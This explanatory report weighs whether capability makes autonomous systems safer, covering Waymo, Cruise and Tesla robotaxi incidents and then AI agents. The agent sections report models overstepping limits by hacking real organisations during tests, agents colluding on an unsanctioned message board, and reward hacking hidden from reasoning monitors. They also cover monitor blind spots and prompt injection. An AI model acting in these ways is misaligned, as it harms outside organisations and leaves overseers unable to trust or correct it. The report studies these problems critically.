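In 2025 Waymos repeatedly and illegally drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo traced this to its software and issued a recall in December, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update. The update may not have solved the problem everywhere. Austin's public log of driverless-vehicle incidents included two more failures to stop for school buses in 2026 (Dallas Observer, 2026), though the log isn't limited to Waymo.

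In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Understanding AI reports that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact, which removed about seven-eighths of its kinetic energy. Waymo says a human couldn't have braked as quickly. That may be true, but an attentive human might already have been driving more slowly, since it was drop-off time and the car was about 40 feet outside a zone with a 15 mph limit. The NTSB has opened an investigation, and Waymo hasn't recalled its cars over this crash.

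In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo had begun expanding onto freeways only a few months earlier, so greater capability may have exposed the software to situations it couldn't yet handle.

Waymos sometimes break traffic laws too. In May 2026 a driver in Dallas filmed one creeping into a junction and then running a red light, according to the Dallas Express' *Waymo Self-Driving Car Red Light Violation Caught On Camera In Dallas* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Human drivers run red lights every day, and one video can't show whether Waymos do it more or less often.

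### Stopping in the wrong place

The more distinctive problem is excessive caution. When a driverless car's software can't determine how to proceed, the car usually stops, which is safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane just beyond an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past, but just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to go around the Waymo collided with a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

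This is a clear example of relocated harm, and Waymo's headline figures leave out crashes like it. The company counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, because police data also omit cars that weren't hit. The rule applies equally to Waymos and human drivers, but it leaves out more of the harm involving Waymos if driverless cars obstruct traffic more often than human drivers do. Such crashes appear to be uncommon. Only 2 of Understanding AI's 78 cases, including this one, involved no contact with the Waymo, and in the other the Waymo's role was slight.

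Stopping can also make an injury worse. In November 2025 a teenager opened the door of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot, then stayed on top of it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off. His foot wasn't broken. A human driver would have moved the car at once. But staying still is usually safer after a collision. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi moved after one and dragged an injured woman along the road.

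A whole fleet can stop for the same reason at the same time. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymos stalled at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo said that a surge of requests had delayed the replies. Human drivers also handle dark traffic lights badly, but they don't depend on a shared remote service. Waymo promised an update that would give the cars more information about power cuts.

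Stalled cars have also got in the way of emergency crews. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin that killed three people, according to the Dallas Observer. In Dallas, a constable had to move a stalled Waymo out of firefighters' way after an explosion destroyed a block of flats and killed three people, according to Hoodline's *Dallas Constable Shoves Stalled Waymo From Firefighters Lane In Deadly Blast Chaos* (2026). Neither account explains why the car stopped or describes a remedy.

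None of the crash studies counts harm caused by delays. If a Waymo delays an ambulance by five minutes and the patient dies, the death appears in no crash report. There is no evidence that a Waymo has caused such a death, but nobody seems to be measuring the delays systematically. A low offset share for crashes therefore doesn't rule out other harm to the people around driverless cars.

### What is known about deaths

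The record of driverless cars is still too short to show directly that they save lives, though advocates often make that argument. Published accounts describe three deaths in crashes involving driverless Waymos.

On 19 January 2025, a speeding car hit a Waymo stopped at a red light in San Francisco, in a six-car pile-up that killed one person, according to SegmentFault. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo slowing to turn right. Another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). On 7 August 2026, a vehicle in Dallas hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo, as FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports. Axios cites a report that the police found nobody at fault.

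A fourth crash may have been fatal. On 16 November 2026, a car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into another Waymo. The car's driver was in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

No Waymo appears to have started any of these collisions. They all still count in a fair comparison, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

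About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles up to June 2026 would have involved 3.3 deaths on average. Two of the three known deaths happened within those miles. At the national rate, there would be a 37% chance of two or fewer deaths and a 4% chance of none, so even a record of zero would barely have ruled out that rate.

The IIHS data allow a closer comparison than the national rate, which includes rural roads and freeways. The national rate also counts deaths, while Waymo's record counts vehicles in fatal crashes, and one death often involves two or more vehicles. In the four urban areas, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles of driving off freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about six fatal crashes, but it was in two.

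That is 67% fewer, similar to the reduction in crashes of all kinds. But if Waymo were no safer than human drivers, it would still have a record at least this good about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's fatal crash rate runs from 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. If fatal crashes continued at the same rate, the difference would become statistically significant after roughly another 135 million miles, or about eight months of driving at Waymo's early-2026 pace.

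Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries together because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone. The 95% reduction in that category represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. That is strong evidence despite the small numbers, though Waymo leaves out a case when it can't obtain the police report in time. The three crashes happened in San Francisco and the Phoenix area, so they probably include the two fatal ones.

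Waymo also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This helps explain how driverless cars could save lives, but Waymo designed both the software and the test, and a reconstruction of old crashes can't include new ones that the software would cause.

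## Cruise and Tesla robotaxis

A company can remove the driver without matching Waymo's low crash rates. Cruise lost its permits to run driverless cars in California after one dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Tesla has gone from robotaxis with a human monitor on board to cars with no steering wheel, and the public data can't yet show how safe either is.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

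Cruise, which GM bought in 2016, began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars was waiting at a red light with nobody aboard, and a Nissan with a human driver was in the next lane. Cruise (2024) later published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The table follows Exponent's timeline, but its first two speeds come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combines the two investigations.

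| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman steps onto the crossing ahead, against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands the car to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
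| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over, with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts, and people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, then about another second to brake at that speed.

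Software can react faster than that. Exponent's own figures cast doubt on its claim that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had responded when the Nissan hit the woman. The Cruise car needed about 21 feet to stop, and at that moment it was still roughly 75 feet from the place where it later hit her. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that could meet, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's path.

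Koopman adds that California law requires drivers to slow down, but the car sped up while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane because the software predicted she would be gone in time. Koopman also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard, comparing the car with a human where humans are slow and with immature software where a human would have done better.

The dragging has a clearer explanation. After an impact, Cruise's software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out which part of the car had been hit. The woman was so close and so low at that point that the car's lidars (laser sensors) detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have stayed where it was. Instead, the car began pulling over to the outermost lane.

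The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have begun the manoeuvre. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software kept searching for a better place to stop. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, and a check for mechanical trouble detected the mismatch in wheel speeds. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

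### A safety function that caused an injury

Cruise designed the pull-over to reduce risk. A car that stops in a traffic lane after a collision may be hit again, and it blocks the road. Engineers call the state a car reaches after pulling over a "minimal risk condition", though the standard definition requires only a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Koopman suggests that public anger about stranded robotaxis may also have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly.

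Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car pulled over as Cruise intended it to after a side collision, but this was not a side collision. Exponent accepts that an attentive human would have known the car had struck something and would not have driven on without checking. Human drivers do sometimes drag pedestrians, for instance while fleeing, but not because they are pulling over for safety. The crash is an unusually clear case of relocated harm because a function meant to protect people after a collision injured the person who most needed protection.

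Nobody has published a count of the crashes that pulling over prevented, so we can't calculate its offset share. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 cars, estimates that pulling over could cause one collision with the potential for serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. If the estimate is right, the chance of such a crash by then was between 5% and 39%, so the true rate may well be near one per 10 million miles.

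Cruise responded with an update that would have kept the car still in this crash. Staying still can also do harm, as it did when a Waymo remained on a teenager's foot for eight minutes. Koopman would rather have the car wait for a person to assess the situation. The Cruise car paused for only a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected to it within 5 seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for their confirmation, or keeping a safety driver in the car, could have avoided the dragging entirely. Waiting a few seconds seems to have little downside, since it would seldom delay traffic much.

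### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineering director messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed officials that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, internet trouble probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. They did discuss the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments, and NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours.

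California DMV (2023) gives a different account. It says the video ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned what happened next from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which video the DMV saw, and it interviewed no regulators. It found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead them. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and said executives were preoccupied with news reports that had left out the Nissan.

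Cruise's written reports matter more for anyone who relies on crash data. Under the Standing General Order, the company sent NHTSA one report a day after the crash and another after ten days, and both omitted the dragging. A researcher who had only those reports would have learned that another driver threw a pedestrian in front of a braking robotaxi. That is accurate, but it leaves out the dragging, which was a new kind of failure and the kind the order is most useful for finding.

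The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October but let the company keep testing with a safety driver. The agency cited both unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise stopped all its driverless operations two days after the suspension. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

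In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis and turned to driver assistance for private cars. GM cited the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, so the crash may not have been the only cause. One crash also doesn't show that Cruise's cars crashed more often than Waymo's, but Cruise had removed the driver before its software could handle a person under the car.

### Fourteen crashes in Austin

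Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor. By mid-February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) calculates a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles driven. That is about four times the rate in Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers, which is one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

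For months, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could tell what had happened in these crashes, because Tesla redacted all its crash narratives, the only operator of driverless systems to do so. In May 2026 it released all 17 it had filed by then, and Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault, though some were concerning. EVwire calculates an average speed of 5.9 mph in the crashes. In several cases, another vehicle, a scooter or a pedicab ran into a stationary Tesla.

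At least two Tesla robotaxi crashes happened while a remote operator was driving, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*. In July 2025, the operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence, and the monitor on board reported minor injuries. In January 2026, a remotely driven robotaxi hit a construction barricade. Both crashes appear in the robotaxis' record even though a person was steering.

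### Why the fourfold figure mixes definitions

The robotaxi reports and Tesla's statistics on customers' cars count different things.

| | Robotaxi crashes reported to NHTSA | Tesla's customer-car statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest crash counted | Almost any contact, with exceptions for damage of $1,000 or less | A collision that nearly sets off an airbag |
| Time limit for counting the system as on | 30 seconds before the crash | 5 seconds before impact |
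| Where the cars drive | One city, in the first eight months | All kinds of road across North America |
| Human backup | A monitor, a remote operator or both | The owner, in the driver's seat |

The comparison depends most on how minor a crash can be and still count. At Tesla's benchmark rate, 800,000 miles would produce 3.5 minor collisions. If only three or four of the 14 robotaxi crashes were hard enough to meet Tesla's definition, the fourfold difference would disappear. That is quite possible, since the average speed in the crashes was 5.9 mph.

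Waymo's reports to NHTSA allow a closer comparison. Its driverless cars had 7.4 reported crashes per million miles through the end of 2024, while Tesla's 14 crashes equal about 17.5 per million, with a rough 95% interval of 10 to 29. Waymo's count also dates from before NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor collisions. Tesla's robotaxis therefore probably had more crashes per mile than Waymo's, unless the mileage estimate is badly wrong or Austin's streets are much harder to drive.

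### Taking the monitors out

The monitors make the early record even harder to interpret, because when a monitor stops the car before it hits something, there is no crash to report. Suppose another driver hit the Tesla in six of the 14 crashes, which no monitor could have prevented, and the software caused the other eight. If monitors prevented half of the crashes the software would otherwise have caused, the cars would have had 22 crashes without them, or one every 36,000 miles. If monitors prevented nine in ten, which would also fit the 14 reports, the total would have been 86, or one every 9,300 miles.

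The safety record of supervised software reflects both the software and its supervisors. Before a company treats a good supervised record as a reason to remove its monitors, it needs to know how often they intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't. Human involvement can also make the record worse, since the fence and barricade crashes may reflect problems with remote driving more than with Tesla's software.

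Supervisors don't guarantee a good safety record, either. NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, another robotaxi developer, in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, every car had a human monitor in the driver's seat. Some cars had changed lanes into other vehicles. Avride said its crash rate per mile was falling, and in August it recalled 223 vehicles to update their software.

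Tesla began running some Austin cars without monitors in January 2026 and later did the same in Dallas and Houston, according to *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four more reported crashes by July, including another under a remote operator. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, reports only two from mid-June to mid-July, and in both a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the earlier rate would also have produced about two crashes if the cars covered 100,000 miles that month.

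In one report from September, a Model Y carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near roadworks, and one of the riders said they had sought medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*).

Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. They have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a monitor who saw a crash coming could not take over in the usual way. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

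*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the two months after the launch. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four of the eight happened in driverless service, all at about 5 mph or less, while the two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver.

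On 9 October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) lists three videos as evidence and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition and open a full investigation. A robotaxi could speed past schools for a long time without crashing, so a low crash count would not disprove the allegation.

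The same document puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, including Model Ys and Cybercabs. A month earlier, NHTSA had given the same estimate for Cybercabs alone, so the figure is only rough. It also doesn't show how many cars were carrying passengers or how far they drove. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven. That could be true, but testing it requires reliable mileage figures for cars with and without monitors, reported separately.

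A fair comparison would use only the miles driven with no monitor aboard and list every takeover by a remote operator. It would count the crashes serious enough that someone would normally call the police, and compare them with human crashes on the same streets at the same hours. Human drivers in the Austin area have about 3.5 such crashes per million miles. If Tesla's cars had half as many, it would take about 4.6 million miles without monitors to show that they were safer than human drivers. That is nearly six times the distance over which the first 14 crashes occurred.

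## General-purpose AI agents

An AI agent is a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that can use tools like a web browser or a command line and carry out a task in many steps. The same agent may fix a program, search a company's records and answer email. Its user may approve every step, check its work occasionally, or see only the result.

More capable agents make fewer of the mistakes that weaker ones make. But in 2026 some of the most capable agents broke into outside organisations' computers during tests, which weaker ones could hardly have done. The evidence doesn't show whether total harm is rising or falling.

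### The case that capability brings safety

Much of the harm a weak model does comes from mistakes, such as misreading an instruction, deleting the wrong file or inventing a medicine's dose. A stronger model makes fewer such errors, keeps track of more rules at once, and is better at working out what a user meant but didn't say. It should also be harder to trick with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email for the agent to follow. On this view, people mostly want things that a capable enough model can understand, so a model that is good at following instructions will also be safe.

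Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He called safety and capabilities "correlated in many ways" and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He also wanted safety to progress faster relative to capability, so he was not claiming that capability is enough.

Anthropic's system cards, its published safety reports on its models, provide some support. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every measure the company had. A well-aligned model does what its developers and users intend.

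Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) compares models in a simulated hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, had generally become less common across its released models.

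But newer models differ from older ones in their training as well as their capability. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, and thinks this may account for some of the improvement. If so, the models improved at least partly because the company worked on that problem, and a more capable model without the extra training might have been no better.

Prompt injection is also more likely to succeed when attackers can try more often. In Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, but when attackers had 100 attempts, at least one succeeded 63% of the time. An agent that reads thousands of web pages gives attackers many more chances than a chatbot that reads none.

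### Better behaved but trusted with more

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic judged that the model was its best-aligned yet probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

A more reliable agent could cause larger losses if a company gives it more tasks and more access. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day, one task in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and each failure costs $1,000. The average loss is $100 a day. A better agent fails half as often, so the company gives it five times as many tasks and access to the payment system, where a failure costs $4,000. The average loss is now $1,000 a day.

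The company might still be better off, since the agent does five times as much work and the loss per task has only doubled, from 10 cents to 20. But other people, such as customers whose data the agent leaks, may bear some of the losses.

Greater capability led to this increase only because the company chose to give the agent more access. The company could have kept the old limits and halved its losses. How much a model's improved behaviour lowers risk therefore depends on what people let it do, and people usually buy a better agent to give it more to do.

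### What safety benchmarks measure

Claims that models are getting safer often rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They tested dozens of models on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined each model's results into one capability score. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranking.

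Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including tests of ethical knowledge and truthfulness. A developer could therefore raise its safety scores just by building a more capable model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules, did not reliably improve with capability, however. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous because they answered more of the questions correctly.

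The strong correlations partly support the assumption. If more capable models give fewer false answers, their users are better off, whatever the benchmark is called. But the correlations also mean that good scores on these tests are weak evidence about the dangers that capability doesn't remove. A model can know the right answer to a question about ethics and still break a rule to finish a task. Anthropic saw this in Claude Fable 5, which justified fixing prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical.

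The correlations can also change. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the truthfulness test TruthfulQA in 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful, because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. Ren and colleagues later studied chat models, which companies train further to give helpful and accurate answers, and found that the more capable ones did better. Those models were much weaker than the models of 2026 and mostly answered questions, so the study's correlations may not hold for agents that work for hours.

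### Errors on longer and harder tasks

An agent that makes fewer errors per step can still make more errors per task, because people give more capable agents longer tasks. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of steps, a 10-step task has about a 10% chance of containing one. If a better agent makes one in 0.1% of steps but works for 200 steps, the chance is 18%. This calculation does not account for better agents also catching more of their own mistakes.

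Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the kind of error changes. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that appears every time it attempts the same task, and variance is the part that differs from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence".

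Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often as incoherent as smaller ones, or more so. The researchers conclude that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise in larger models while their total error falls, as long as bias falls faster than variance. But a higher share does affect which precautions work. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer removes much of the variance, which helps with a calculation but can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

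Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's simulated exercise fits this account poorly, because it took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, which is a fairly consistent failure. Consistent and inconsistent failures probably both matter, and voting would not prevent the consistent ones.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

Companies test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that models in three such tests had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth case. The four incidents involved four Claude models and seven test runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

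The harm was real but limited. One model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the real internet as part of a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, which it defines as continuing a task even when this could do harm. Its researchers reran the models from points within the incidents, sometimes after changing the evidence available to the models.

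| Model | How its reasoning described the target | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite strong signs that it was real | It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | A copy of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake | It stopped in the original incident but continued in most reruns |

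Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July observation that only the most recent model, a research model, had recognised a real target and stopped unprompted. The reruns suggest that this was partly luck. The research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 but more willing to admit its biased reasoning when questioned, so capability alone doesn't determine how a model behaves.

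Anthropic does not consider these failures a new kind of misalignment, since it had seen milder versions in earlier models. The newer failures could do more damage. A model that stops after 20 minutes cannot spend a day breaking into a company, however reckless it is. Even if successive models were equally reckless, the harm they could cause would grow with capability.

#### Tests by the UK government and OpenAI

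The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a rough 95% interval of 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. A misconfiguration can't explain this, because the institute intended the model to have internet access.

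Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because those models more often notice that they are in a test.

The disagreement matters a great deal for the assumption. If training improved the models, the fall from 80% to 30% should carry over at least partly to real use. If the models behave better because they recognise tests, the fall may not carry over, and tests will become less informative as models get better at recognising them. Anthropic's own result is similarly hard to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

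In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic found no such coordination in its four incidents. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

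#### How far the incidents apply to ordinary use

Most users never ask an agent to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The company had also switched off safeguards used in its public products. It tested those safeguards on the three incidents it studied in depth and found that the filters that block hacking requests in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three. A separate filter on coding agents' actions would have stopped two.

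Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and check it for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitors' assessment relied on that description. Such monitors may therefore work worst when a model's account of its actions is wrong but convincing.

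Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. Anthropic has since added one, but it expects that other gaps remain.

### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

A training experiment at Google shows that a visible measure of bad behaviour can improve while the behaviour gets worse. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader rewards successful attempts. A model can sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check that reasoning for signs of reward hacking.

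Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in more detail. The 61% refers to how often words associated with hacking appeared. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.

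| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, but a developer who counted only the suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The penalty probably caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned, because hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since models often discover more of them as training goes on. If the total would have reached 126 without the penalty, with 11.2% unmentioned, the penalty prevented no shortcuts and led the model to omit about 32 that it would otherwise have mentioned.

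The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. It also shows the effect of a training mistake, not of greater capability. A model needs some capability to solve a problem while leaving things out of its reasoning, but that ability doesn't simply grow with each generation. Cheng notes that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro could control the content of its written reasoning better than any current model. Google found no sabotage of safety monitoring by Gemini 4 Argon in tests designed to tempt it, though the model tried to game its grading on rare occasions during training.

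### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews suggest that better alignment is not the main reason current models have not caused a catastrophe, which gives us less reason to expect more capable models to stay safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The first of its eight claims is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Later claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how well safeguards would contain the damage. Anthropic lists several ways the assessment could be wrong. For example, capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

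Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

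This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

If an AI agent poses little risk because its capabilities are limited, making it more capable will increase the risk unless alignment or safeguards improve enough to compensate. In 2025 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities. Anthropic's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" between its two 2026 reports, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

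The limits on capability also appear to be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a different danger, that AI could speed up its own development. METR had much more access for this review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

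### How people supervise coding agents

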